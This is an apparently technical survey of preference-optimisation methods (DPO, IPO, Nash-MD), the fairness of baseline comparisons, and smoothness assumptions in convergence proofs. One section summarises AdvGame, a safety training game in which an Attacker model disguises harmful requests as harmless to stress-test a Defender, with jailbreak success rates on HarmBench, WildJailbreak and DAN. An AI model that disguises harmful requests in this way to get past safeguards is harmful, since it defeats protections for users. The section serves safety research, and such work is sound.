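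*ConfPO* (2025) also reports that most variants of DPO, including IPO, have no consistent advantage over it. It reports one exception, SimPO, with significant gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested SimPO and did not find it to be an exception. Their finding deserves more weight, because *ConfPO* relies on results that other papers obtained with varying amounts of tuning.

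There is little evidence that IPO trains better chat models than DPO from a fixed dataset. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues in the previous section, IPO trailed DPO by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. This does not refute the mathematical case for IPO, which concerns the policy that minimises the loss. Developers usually stop training long before reaching that policy, and stopping early may already give DPO much of the protection that IPO was meant to provide.

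### IPO on fresh samples and the link to Nash-MD

IPO has done better when the policy generates its own training pairs. In the online version from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, the current policy π writes both responses to each prompt, and a separate preference model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss includes the pair in both orders, with weights p and 1 − p. Training does not differentiate through the sampling.

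This changes what the optimum means. Offline IPO looks for the policy that does best against μ:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ)

If the opponents come from π itself, training can come to rest only at a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ).

Now π appears on both sides, so the policy must be the best reply to itself. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two players can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player chooses a policy, and the payoff is that policy's probability of winning, minus τ times its KL divergence from π_ref, plus τ times the opponent's KL divergence from π_ref. Without the KL terms, the equilibrium would be a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

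Offline and online IPO give different results in the earlier example, where A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with C, and B wins 95% against C. With a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.1, offline IPO with a uniform μ gives A 37%, B 60% and C 3%, while online IPO settles at 64%, 31% and 6%. As the online policy learns to avoid C, beating C counts for less, and A moves ahead. A strong penalty can prevent this. At τ = 1, the policy stays so close to uniform that C keeps 27%, and B remains slightly ahead of A.

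Munos and colleagues (2023) designed Nash-MD to find such an equilibrium. The policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference, proportional to π^(1−m) π_ref^m, with m between 0 and 1. (The original papers call this number β, but it is unrelated to DPO's β.) When m = 0, the policy plays against itself. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that online IPO has the same expected gradient as this self-play, up to a constant factor.

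The paper also introduces IPO-MD, which applies the IPO loss to pairs from the mixture. For every m, it has the same fixed point as Nash-MD. Nash-MD adjusts the probability of only the response drawn from the current policy, while IPO-MD adjusts the probabilities of both responses in the pair, which can make the gradient less noisy. Neither method can sample exactly from the mixture over whole responses, so both mix the two models' logits one token at a time.

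Online DPO lacks this connection. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF optimum remains a stationary point when DPO trains on its own samples. But when there are two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO agree only if people are indifferent between those responses.

The experiment used a 770-million-parameter policy to summarise news articles, a 3-billion-parameter preference model, and PaLM 2 as the judge. For each method, the researchers tried five values of τ from 0.1 to 10 and chose the best checkpoint. They then repeated training with three random seeds and compared every pair of seeds on 2,000 prompts. PaLM 2 preferred online IPO to online DPO 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the nine comparisons. It also preferred online IPO to Nash-MD 62.1% of the time, but the 51.5% result against IPO-MD was too close to show which method was better.

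The preference model supplies probabilities, so the best margin for each pair is finite under DPO too, and one-sided labels cannot explain IPO's lead here. The lead may come from IPO's different optimum or from how the losses behave during training, but the experiment cannot separate the two. It also covers only one task and a small model, and all methods used the same default learning rate.

IPO's 79.1% win rate over ordinary reinforcement learning is less convincing because of how the researchers chose the checkpoints. They fixed the reinforcement-learning checkpoint after 10,000 steps, then chose the other methods' checkpoints, up to 30,000 steps, by how well they did against that fixed checkpoint.

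### What the baseline shows in safety research

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used DPO and IPO in a training game called AdvGame, described in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. One language model, the Attacker, rewrites harmful requests to seem harmless and harmless requests to seem harmful. Another, the Defender, should answer the harmless requests and steer the harmful ones towards safe information. A judge model picks the better of two results, and the Attacker and Defender train on these preferences at the same time.

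The main version uses the DPO loss. To show how much the choice of loss mattered, the researchers also built an IPO version, which does without the Bradley–Terry assumption, and a version with GRPO, in which the judge gives each response a numerical score. In these results for Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard measures usefulness, and the last three columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded:

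| Version | Arena-Hard | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 55.5 | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 61.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| IPO | 64.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| DPO with scores for single responses | 56.3 | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO without averaged weights | 60.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

DPO and IPO gave nearly the same results, so the game's success does not seem to depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption. The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret, because the GRPO version changed both the judge and the loss. When the DPO version also used scores for single responses, its HarmBench figure rose to 14.1%, almost as high as GRPO's. Much of GRPO's disadvantage may therefore come from the judge.

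AdvGame normally generates training responses with a model whose weights are a moving average of recent ones. Without this averaging (last row), attacks on HarmBench succeeded about four times as often. Both changes had a far larger effect than switching from DPO to IPO. Paulus and colleagues caution that a better search over settings and rewards might improve GRPO.

In research on mislabelled preferences, *One Goal, Many Challenges* compares its method with DPO, IPO and two versions of DPO adapted to wrong labels. IPO is a useful baseline here because its finite target limits the damage a single wrong label can do. A new method for noisy labels should do better than this simple limit alone.

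DPO also appears in studies of what alignment training changes inside a model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains models with DPO, PPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO and examines them with tools such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations. The study includes DPO as one of several methods to compare, with no expectation that it will do better or worse than the others.

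### DPO in open training recipes

A method is a more relevant baseline if developers also use it. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO as widely used after supervised fine-tuning. It cites Tülu 3 (2025), the successor of the model that Ivison and colleagues used, as one of the recipes that tune DPO for particular models. In 2025, the team behind Olmo, a family of open models, released one dataset for supervised fine-tuning, Dolci-Instruct-SFT, and another for DPO, Dolci-Instruct-DPO.

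These releases show that open recipes still use DPO, but not how much it contributes to the finished models or what companies with closed models do. Xu and colleagues noted in 2024 that the best-known commercial systems, ChatGPT and Claude, had used PPO, while DPO was leading on academic benchmarks. IPO does not appear in the recipes that Mahadik and colleagues discuss, so it matters as a baseline mainly because of its simple relation to DPO.

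### What makes a comparison unfair

DPO has few settings, but its results depend heavily on them. Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, with many combinations of β and learning rate. They rated the results in Elo points, a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. At 4B, the best setting scored about 295 points above the worst, enough to win 84.5% of comparisons between them. The best was 176 points above the supervised model and the worst about 120 below it. A new method could therefore beat DPO by a wide margin simply because someone chose poor settings for DPO.

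Copying settings from another paper is risky too. Mahadik and colleagues took the setting that did best of nine on Olmo's preference data and applied it to UltraFeedback, where it was still the best for the 0.6B model but the worst for the 8B and 14B models. They trained each setting with only one random seed, so the exact rankings are uncertain, but noise probably doesn't explain a drop from best to worst at two sizes.

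Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss does not solve the problem. On the chat benchmarks, runs chosen this way scored on average 62% of the way from the best result to the worst. One reason is that the DPO loss depends on β. For the same policy, a margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.474 at β = 0.1 and 0.079 at β = 0.5. But even among runs with equal β, the loss did not reliably predict benchmark results.

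Giving β and τ the same value holds IPO closer to the reference than DPO, which makes the comparison uneven. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows the practical effect in a sweep over τ, where the two methods did about equally well at small values but IPO's score fell much faster as τ grew. Paulus and colleagues used 0.1 for every version of AdvGame, which is at least in the range where the difference mattered little in that sweep.

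The problem is worse when the losses being compared are less closely related. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* sets β to 0.01 for every method that uses a β, including SimPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched for SimPO's β between 2 and 2.5, which is 200 to 250 times as large. Unless the two papers scale the loss differently, SimPO had little chance of performing well in the first paper's comparison.

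*Pre-DPO* offers a better example. It first fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of settings for SimPO. It then tried four learning rates for the two best settings of each method. That makes 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, a similar effort. But β and the learning rate interact, so the first stage can discard a β that would have worked well at another learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues recommend tuning the two together.

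A comparison can be fair even if the methods use different learning rates. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for ORPO, a loss that combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Each value may suit its method, but a tenfold difference can also change how far the weights move. Differences inside the models may then reflect the size of the update as much as the loss. Running each method at several learning rates would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the update size.

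DPO is at a disadvantage when its reference policy does not match the data, as Xu and colleagues found on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety and helpfulness. With a reference model trained on the unrelated Alpaca dataset, DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the reference further on safe responses from SafeRLHF raised this to 71.8%. Some of the gain may come directly from the extra training on safe text, but either way, a method that starts from the better model has an advantage.

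Fresh samples made a larger difference on SafeRLHF. Four rounds of iterated DPO raised the safety rate to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, although PPO's responses were far more helpful. Comparing offline DPO with an online method therefore tests the data and the loss together. For this reason, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which combines a fixed preference dataset with rewards collected during training, calls a comparison with purely offline DPO and IPO unfair. The paper builds a version of DPO that learns from the dataset, then derives a reward from the trained policy and continues to explore.

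Response length can distort both training and scores. An IPO implementation that averages log-probabilities over tokens needs a very different τ from one that sums them, so a paper should report which it used. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, and the 2023 summaries showed that one word about conciseness in the judge's prompt can change the winner.

The choice of benchmark matters even when the judge is reliable. For Mahadik and colleagues' 4B model, the best learning rate for chat was 4 × 10⁻⁷, while the best for fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning was five times higher. A researcher who tunes DPO on one type of benchmark and reports results on the other will underrate DPO. Very small models are also a poor basis for tuning. Two judge models largely agreed on the ranking of settings at 1.7B and above, but their rankings were negatively correlated at 0.6B.

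Tuning a baseline properly can take a lot of compute, and the project by Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,800 GPU-hours. They found that short runs of the target model can save much of this compute. For the 4B model, the setting that led after 600 steps (about 30% of training) was also the best at the end, whereas the best setting for the 1.7B model was the worst for the 4B model.

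## What smoothness means and what a convergence proof does with it

Benchmarks compare trained models, whereas a convergence proof concerns the training itself. It limits how many steps an algorithm needs before the gradient of the loss becomes small. Most such proofs assume that the loss is smooth, an assumption that Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, describe as pervasive. The simplest algorithm is gradient descent, which repeats the step

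x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇f(x_k),

where f is the loss and η > 0 is the step size, or learning rate. In this section x stands for whatever numbers the algorithm adjusts, not for the prompt.

### A limit on curvature

A function f is L-smooth if, for any two points x and x′,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Moving a distance of 1 can therefore change the gradient by at most L. In calculus, "smooth" often means instead that a function has derivatives of every order. The function x⁴ is smooth in this sense, but it is not L-smooth for any L.

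If f has continuous second derivatives, it is L-smooth exactly when its curvature never exceeds L in absolute value. With one variable, this means |f″(x)| ≤ L for every x. With several variables, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and its norm, which is the largest absolute curvature in any direction, must be at most L at every point.

L-smoothness limits downward curvature as well as upward curvature. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, describe the assumption as an upper bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. An upper bound is enough for the descent inequality below, but not for L-smoothness. For example, −x⁴ meets the bound because its curvature, −12x², is never above zero, but its gradient changes faster and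 faster as x grows.

### Steps longer than 2/L

The function f(x) = (L/2)x² has curvature L everywhere and gradient Lx, so each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηL. The iterates shrink towards the minimum at zero if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, and they diverge if η > 2/L. With L = 10 and a start at x = 1, the limit is η = 0.2:

| Step size η | Multiplier | x after ten steps |
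|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 57.7 |

At η = 0.25 every step goes in the right direction but overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from.

### The descent inequality

Smoothness rules out such overshooting for short enough steps. The change in f along a step d is the integral of the slope along the way:

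f(x + d) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + td)·d dt

After a fraction t of the step, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most Lt‖d‖. Replacing it with ∇f(x) therefore causes an error of at most ∫₀¹ Lt‖d‖² dt, which is (L/2)‖d‖². This gives the descent inequality:

f(x + d) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d + (L/2)‖d‖²

For a gradient step, d = −η∇f(x), and the inequality becomes

f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(x_k)‖².

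The loss falls whenever η < 2/L and the gradient is not zero. If η ≤ 1/L, the bracket is at least 1/2, so each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f(x_k)‖².

The total fall over T steps cannot exceed f₀ − f*, where f₀ is the starting loss and f* is a value below which the loss never goes. Adding up the T decreases gives

(η/2) Σ ‖∇f(x_k)‖² ≤ f₀ − f*.

The smallest term of a sum is at most the average, so

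min_{k<T} ‖∇f(x_k)‖² ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηT).

The DPO loss, for example, starts at 0.693 and cannot fall below zero. If it were 1-smooth in the variables that the algorithm adjusts, the gradient norm would be at most 0.012 at some point during 10,000 steps of size 1. If L were 100, the largest step size covered by the proof would be 0.01, and the same guarantee would take a million steps. The smallest gradient need not occur at the last step, and the result does not identify where it occurs.

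### Noisy gradients

In practice each step uses a gradient estimated from a batch of preference pairs. Suppose the estimate is right on average and its mean squared distance from the true gradient is v. The noise cancels on average in the term ∇f(x)·d, but it lengthens the step and so adds up to Lη²v/2 to the expected loss. Repeating the sum gives, for η ≤ 1/L,

average expected ‖∇f(x_k)‖² ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηT) + ηLv.

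The last term does not shrink with more steps. Larger batches reduce it, since averaging over 64 randomly chosen pairs from a large dataset divides v by about 64. A smaller step size η reduces it too, but enlarges the other term. The usual compromise is to set η proportional to 1/√T, which makes the whole bound fall like 1/√T too. Reducing the bound to a tenth then takes 100 times as many steps, compared with 10 times without noise.

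*Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) proves the same rate without assuming a fixed v, provided the loss on each example is smooth. It measures noise as the gap between the lowest average loss and the average of the lowest losses on individual examples. Under DPO, an unrestricted policy can always bring the loss on a single label near zero. But if 65% of the labels for a pair favour one response, the lowest average loss is 0.647, so the gap is also 0.647. With one label per pair and a policy flexible enough to fit every label, the gap is zero.

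### Saddle points and minima at infinity

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, and it need not be a minimum. The function u² + cos v is 2-smooth and never falls below −1. Gradient descent from u = 1, v = 0 leaves v unchanged and moves u to zero, where the gradient vanishes and the function equals 1. That point is a saddle, because the function rises when u changes and falls when v changes.

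Even a tiny displacement of v would have let the algorithm escape. Weissmann (2026) explains in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* that, under suitable conditions and with small constant steps, gradient descent from a random start has probability one of avoiding saddles that have a direction of negative curvature. But this result does not bound how long the escape takes.

The gradient can also approach zero when there is no stationary point. On the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−x)), gradient descent increases x forever while the slope approaches zero. With one-sided labels, DPO increases the margin h in the same way, and a run whose margins grow without limit can still satisfy the convergence guarantee. A run with likelihood displacement can also satisfy it, because the loss depends only on h.

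### Other conditions in convergence proofs

Proofs often combine smoothness with other conditions:

- A Lipschitz loss has a gradient of limited size, ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ G. This limits the slope, whereas smoothness limits how fast the slope changes.
- A convex function never lies above the straight line between two points on its graph, so its curvature is never negative.
- A μ-strongly convex function has curvature of at least μ > 0 in every direction. Smoothness sets a ceiling on curvature and strong convexity a floor.
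- The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires ½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*), where f* is now the greatest lower bound of f and μ > 0. The gradient can then be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value.

Simple functions separate them:

| Function | Lipschitz | Smooth | Convex | Strongly convex | PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| log(1 + e^(−x)) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
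| ½x² | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (u + v)² | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| x² + 3 sin²x | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| sin x | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| x⁴ | no | no | yes | no | no |

A Lipschitz loss need not be smooth. For example, |x| is Lipschitz, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The function ½x² is smooth but not Lipschitz, because its curvature is 1 everywhere while its slope grows without limit. The logistic loss is both Lipschitz and smooth, with a slope of at most 1 in size and a curvature of at most 1/4 (Telgarsky, 2022, *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data*). DPO applies the logistic loss to βh, so its slope in h is at most β in size and its curvature in h is at most β²/4.

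Convexity turns the bound on the gradient into a bound on the loss. If f is convex and L-smooth with a minimum at x*, and η ≤ 1/L, then after T steps

f(x_T) − f* ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2ηT).

Convergence is faster under the PL condition, and Karimi and colleagues give a one-line proof. Each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖², which under the PL condition is at least ημ(f − f*). The distance of the loss from its minimum is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − ημ at each step. If η = 1/L and μ is a hundredth of L, the distance falls to 1% of its starting value within 459 steps. With noisy gradients and a constant step size, the loss approaches a level above the minimum at a similar exponential rate, and the gap between that level and the minimum is proportional to η.

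Strong convexity implies the PL condition, but some functions satisfy the PL condition without being strongly convex. Two examples are (u + v)², which is flat along the line u = −v, and x² + 3 sin²x, which curves downwards in places. Every stationary point of a PL function is a global minimum. Karimi and colleagues point out that the losses of typical deep networks have stationary points that are not global minima, so these losses cannot satisfy the condition everywhere.

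The logistic loss satisfies the PL condition only on bounded sets. The best constant μ is about 0.003 for |x| ≤ 5 and 0.00002 for |x| ≤ 10. Karimi and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the iterates stay bounded if the set of solutions is finite. This argument does not apply to one-sided labels, because the logistic loss then has no finite minimum.

### Bounded regions and generalised smoothness

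The curvature of x⁴ is 12x², so no single L bounds it on the whole line. The function is 12-smooth on |x| ≤ 1 and 1,200-smooth on |x| ≤ 10. The safe step size therefore depends on the starting point. With η = 0.1, gradient descent starting from 1 moves to 0.6 and then on towards zero. Starting from 3, it jumps to −7.8, then to 182, and diverges.

A proof can assume smoothness only on a bounded region, but then either the proof must show that the iterates stay inside or the algorithm must be changed to move them back. Zhang and colleagues object that L can become very large on such a region, which makes the guaranteed rate slow. They also measured curvature while training neural networks, including a recurrent language model. The curvature varied greatly between steps and tended to be higher where the gradient was larger, especially in the language model.

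They therefore proposed (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which lets the limit on curvature grow with the gradient:

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖

The function x⁴ satisfies this everywhere with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1. At x = 2, for example, the gradient is 32 and the curvature is 48, which equals 16 + 1 × 32.

The condition suggests taking smaller steps, relative to the gradient, where the gradient is large. Gradient clipping does this by limiting the length of each step. With steps on x⁴ capped at 0.5, the run from x = 3 with η = 0.1 moves to 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.6, and eventually converges to 0. The ordinary descent inequality is no longer guaranteed for every step length, but a similar inequality holds for sufficiently short steps.

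Zhang and colleagues prove that clipped gradient descent reaches a gradient norm of ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², as under ordinary smoothness. With a fixed step size, the worst-case number of steps also grows almost in proportion to M, the largest gradient norm at any point where the loss is no higher than at the start. The bound for clipping does not contain M, so clipped gradient descent can be faster by an arbitrarily large factor when a bad starting point makes M large.

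*Convex and Non-convex Optimization Under Generalized Smoothness* extends the idea by replacing L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖ with ℓ(‖∇f(x)‖), where ℓ is a non-decreasing function. A constant ℓ gives ordinary smoothness. The bound on curvature can also grow with the loss instead of the gradient. Both kinds of bound hold for e^(−x), because the loss, the size of the slope and the curvature are all equal.

*Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a formula of the (L₀, L₁) kind, applied layer by layer, closely matched curvature estimates from GPT-2 training. Such measurements make the assumption plausible for the weights that training passed through, but they do not prove it for other weights. They were also made on GPT-2's pretraining loss rather than a preference loss.

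### The choice of variable

Smoothness is a property of a function of particular variables, and the same loss can have it in one set of variables and lack it in another. Take DPO with β = 1, two possible responses and a reference policy that gives each a probability of 50%. Let p be the probability of the preferred response and s the difference between the two logits, so that p = σ(s). The margin h equals s, and the loss for a pair is

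−log p = log(1 + e^(−s)).

The loss is smooth in the logits because its curvature as a function of the logit difference s is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. It is not smooth in the probability p, because its curvature in p is 1/p², which grows without bound as p approaches zero. At p = 0.01, the curvature is 0.0099 in s and 10,000 in p.

The choice of variable also changes the size of the gradient. At p = 0.99, the slope is −0.01 with respect to s and −1.01 with respect to p. A proof that the gradient with respect to the logits becomes small therefore does not show that the gradient with respect to the probabilities does.

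The bound on a function's curvature also depends on how distance is measured. Yu and colleagues consider the function (x₁ + … + x_n)⁴/4. With Euclidean length, they bound its curvature by n + 2√n‖∇f‖. If the length of a step is instead the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, and the size of the gradient is the largest absolute value among its coordinates, the bound is 1 + 2‖∇f‖, which does not depend on n.

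The chain rule shows what happens when s itself depends on a weight θ:

d²f/dθ² = f″(s)·(ds/dθ)² + f′(s)·d²s/dθ²

If s = 100θ, the curvature in θ is 10,000 times the curvature in s, so the largest safe step is 10,000 times smaller. If s = θ², the squared error (s − 5)² has constant curvature 2 in s, but its curvature in θ is 12θ² − 20, which grows without bound, so the error is not globally smooth in θ. Training a language model changes its weights, so a limit on curvature in the logits gives a safe learning rate only with limits on how fast the logits change with the weights and how fast that rate itself changes.

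## Smoothness for neural language models

A log-linear policy is a softmax policy whose logits are a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response, so its margin h is linear in its weights. In a neural language model, the weights act through many layers, so h is nonlinear in them, and its curvature adds a second term to the curvature of the loss.

### The two terms of the Hessian

For one preference pair the loss is ℓ(h(θ)), where θ stands for all the weights that training changes. With many weights, the chain rule for second derivatives becomes

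∇²[ℓ(h(θ))] = ℓ″(h) ∇h∇hᵀ + ℓ′(h) ∇²h.

The first term is the curvature of the loss in h, scaled by how strongly the weights move h. The second is the curvature of h itself, multiplied by the slope of the loss. Suppose that ‖∇h‖ never exceeds G and ‖∇²h‖ never exceeds M. The DPO loss has a curvature in h of at most β²/4 and a slope of at most β in size, so

L ≤ β²G²/4 + βM.

The IPO loss has a constant curvature of 2 in h and a slope of 2(h − 1/(2τ)). Its curvature in the weights is therefore at most

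2G² + 2|h − 1/(2τ)|M.

DPO's bound holds for every margin, but IPO's grows with the margin's distance from the target. IPO is therefore smooth only if the margins are also bounded, or if M = 0, as with a log-linear policy.

With G = 100, M = 1,000 and β = τ = 0.1, the DPO bound is 25 + 100 = 125, and the IPO bound at h = 0 is 20,000 + 10,000 = 30,000. Most of this gap comes from the different scales of the two losses. At h = 0, the IPO loss is 200 times as steep in h as the DPO loss, and dividing the IPO loss by 200 lowers its bound to 150.

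The first DPO term is proportional to β² and the second to β, so the curvature of h matters more when β is small. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) instead gives DPO a smoothness constant of order L_f²/β, where L_f is a Lipschitz constant for the model. This constant wrongly decreases as β increases. For small β it is only larger than necessary, but for large β it implies that the loss is almost flat, when the chain rule allows it to be sharply curved.

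A bound on curvature in h alone is easier to prove than a bound on curvature in the network's weights, and it is easy to mistake for one. The "bounded Hessian" in *Margin Adaptive DPO* is a bound in h alone, since the proof differentiates twice with respect to h and never with respect to the weights.

A bound on the second derivative of the DPO loss with respect to h is useful even without M. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) speeds up DPO by replacing h with a random estimate that is correct on average. The resulting gradient is still biased, because the slope of the loss is not a linear function of h. The paper bounds this bias using the variances of the estimates of h and ∇h, together with bounds of β²/4 and β³/(6√3) on the second and third derivatives of the loss with respect to h.

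### How a falling loss bounds IPO's margins

IPO can obtain its missing bound from the loss itself. Training starts at the reference policy, where every margin is zero and the average loss F is exactly 1/(4τ²). The second Hessian term, averaged over all pairs, has a norm of at most 2M times the average of |h − 1/(2τ)|. The average distance from the target cannot exceed the square root of the average squared distance, which is √F. Hence

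‖∇²F‖ ≤ 2G² + 2M√F.

While F stays at or below its starting value, √F is at most 1/(2τ), and so

L ≤ 2G² + M/τ.

Full-batch gradient descent stays in this region if η ≤ 1/L. Suppose a step left it. The curvature bound would hold up to the point of exit, so by the descent inequality, the loss there would be lower than at the start of the step. But the loss at the exit point is 1/(4τ²), which is at least as high as the loss at the start, a contradiction.

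The argument bounds the average loss but only loosely constrains individual margins. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs at τ = 0.1, one margin could be about 1,200 away from its target without raising the average loss above 25.

Other papers bound the margin by assumption. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) limits how much a squared preference loss can differ between two neighbouring policies. This limit holds only while the margins stay within a bound B, and it grows in proportion to B. *CLORE* (2026), which uses a DPO term without a reference policy to shorten a model's reasoning, assumes that no token probability falls below p_min. The log-probabilities of two responses of at most T tokens then differ by at most T|log p_min|. If a reference policy with the same floor is added, the limit on |h| is twice as large. For 200 tokens and a floor of one in a million, |h| could reach about 5,500, and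 IPO's slope could be roughly 1,100 times its starting value. The argument from the loss gives a far smaller constant.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) proves that if every response has a probability of at least p_min, a risk-adjusted IPO loss is Lipschitz in the policy, with a constant proportional to 1/p_min. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of twenty tokens, so p_min is at most about 10⁻⁹⁴ and 1/p_min is at least about 10⁹⁴. This makes the bound too large to be useful for text, although the lemma suits problems with a short list of actions.

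### Noisy steps

The IPO argument fails when each step uses only a batch of pairs, because such a step can raise the full loss. At the start, F lies exactly at the edge of the permitted region, so there is no room for error.

For two pairs with margins 3θ and −θ, with τ = 0.1 and θ = 0, a full gradient step would increase θ. A step with η = 0.01 on a batch containing only the second pair instead lowers θ to −0.1, which raises the full loss from 25 to 26.05. This does not affect smoothness here because the margins are linear, but for a curved h the bound M/τ would no longer apply.

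Generalised smoothness fixes the argument by letting the curvature limit rise with the loss. The inequality ‖∇²F‖ ≤ 2G² + 2M√F holds wherever the bounds G and M hold, inside or outside the original region. The limit also changes gradually, because the gradient of F is at most 2G√F in size and √F therefore changes by at most G per unit of distance the weights move.

A proof can now use a higher ceiling that training rarely reaches. Suppose the steps are small enough that, over the whole run, noise adds no more than the starting loss to the expected loss. Then, by a standard inequality for random processes, the chance that F ever exceeds 100 times its starting value is at most about 2%. Below that ceiling the curvature is at most 2G² + 10M/τ, or 120,000 in the example above, plus a small allowance for a step that crosses the ceiling. Noise therefore makes the curvature bound four times as large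 and the step correspondingly shorter.

Yu and colleagues use related reasoning for convex losses whose curvature limit grows with the gradient. They use the gap between the current loss and its minimum to bound the gradient, and show that with high probability this gap shrinks at nearly the usual rate of 1/√T. They also report that Li and colleagues (2023) obtained the standard rate for noisy gradients on non-convex losses.

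If ‖∇h‖ never falls below some g > 0, the curvature of the loss f on a single IPO pair is at most 2G² + (M/g)‖∇f‖. This gradient-based limit does not carry over to a dataset, because the gradients of different pairs can cancel while the loss remains high, so a limit that depends on the loss is safer for IPO.

### Length and the size of G

All of these bounds assume that G and M exist. The reference policy is frozen, so ∇h is the difference between the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l), each of which is a sum over tokens. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the norm of this difference by 4|y|γ, where |y| is the maximum response length and γ limits how fast the model's token logits change with its weights.

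Setting G = 4|y|γ makes the first DPO term 4β²|y|²γ². At β = 0.1, this term is 16γ² for 20-token responses and 1,600γ² for 200-token responses. The bound on M also sums over tokens, so the second term grows in proportion to length. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes the growth in both terms if β is fixed, but raising β to compensate for the averaging brings it back.

The quadratic growth is a worst case, in which the gradients of all tokens point in the same direction. If they were perpendicular and had equal norms, ‖∇h‖² would grow only in proportion to the number of tokens. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* that in large models the gradients of different responses to the same prompt have low cosine similarity and similar norms. In that case, ‖∇h‖² is about half of what it would be if the gradients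 of the two responses being compared pointed in opposite directions.

### Activations, products of weights and attention

M may not exist for a network with non-smooth activations. ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If h = max(0, θ), the slope of the DPO loss with respect to θ jumps from 0 to −β/2 at θ = 0, so no finite L satisfies the smoothness condition. GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives that avoid this problem, with second derivatives of at most about 0.8 and 0.5 respectively.

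Yang and colleagues, who proposed CPO, argue that a Lipschitz gradient follows from smooth activations such as these together with smooth operations in the loss. This confuses having derivatives of every order with having a Lipschitz gradient, both of which are called "smooth". For example, a network with two weights and h = θ₁θ₂ has derivatives of every order, but at θ₁ = 0 the curvature of the DPO loss in the direction of θ₁ is β²θ₂²/4. At β = 0.1, that is 0.0025 for θ₂ = 1 and 2,500 for θ₂ = 1,000. Layers also multiply weights together, so without a limit on the size of the weights there is no global Lipschitz constant L.

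Attention creates a further difficulty because its output can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. In a self-attention layer, the output at each position is an average of vectors from all positions, weighted by a softmax of inner products. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) considers a position whose own vector is zero. All its inner products are zero, so it attends equally to every position. A small change in that vector shifts the attention weights, and the output moves in proportion to the variance of the other vectors, which has no upper limit. For example, with one-dimensional inputs 0, c and −c and all the layer's parameters equal to 1, the derivative of the output at the zero position with respect to its own input is 67 at c = 10 and 6,667 at c = 100.

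This concerns the layer's inputs, while training changes the weights. But the inputs of every later layer depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the steep derivative enters ∇h through the chain rule. Larger query and key weights have the same effect as larger inputs.

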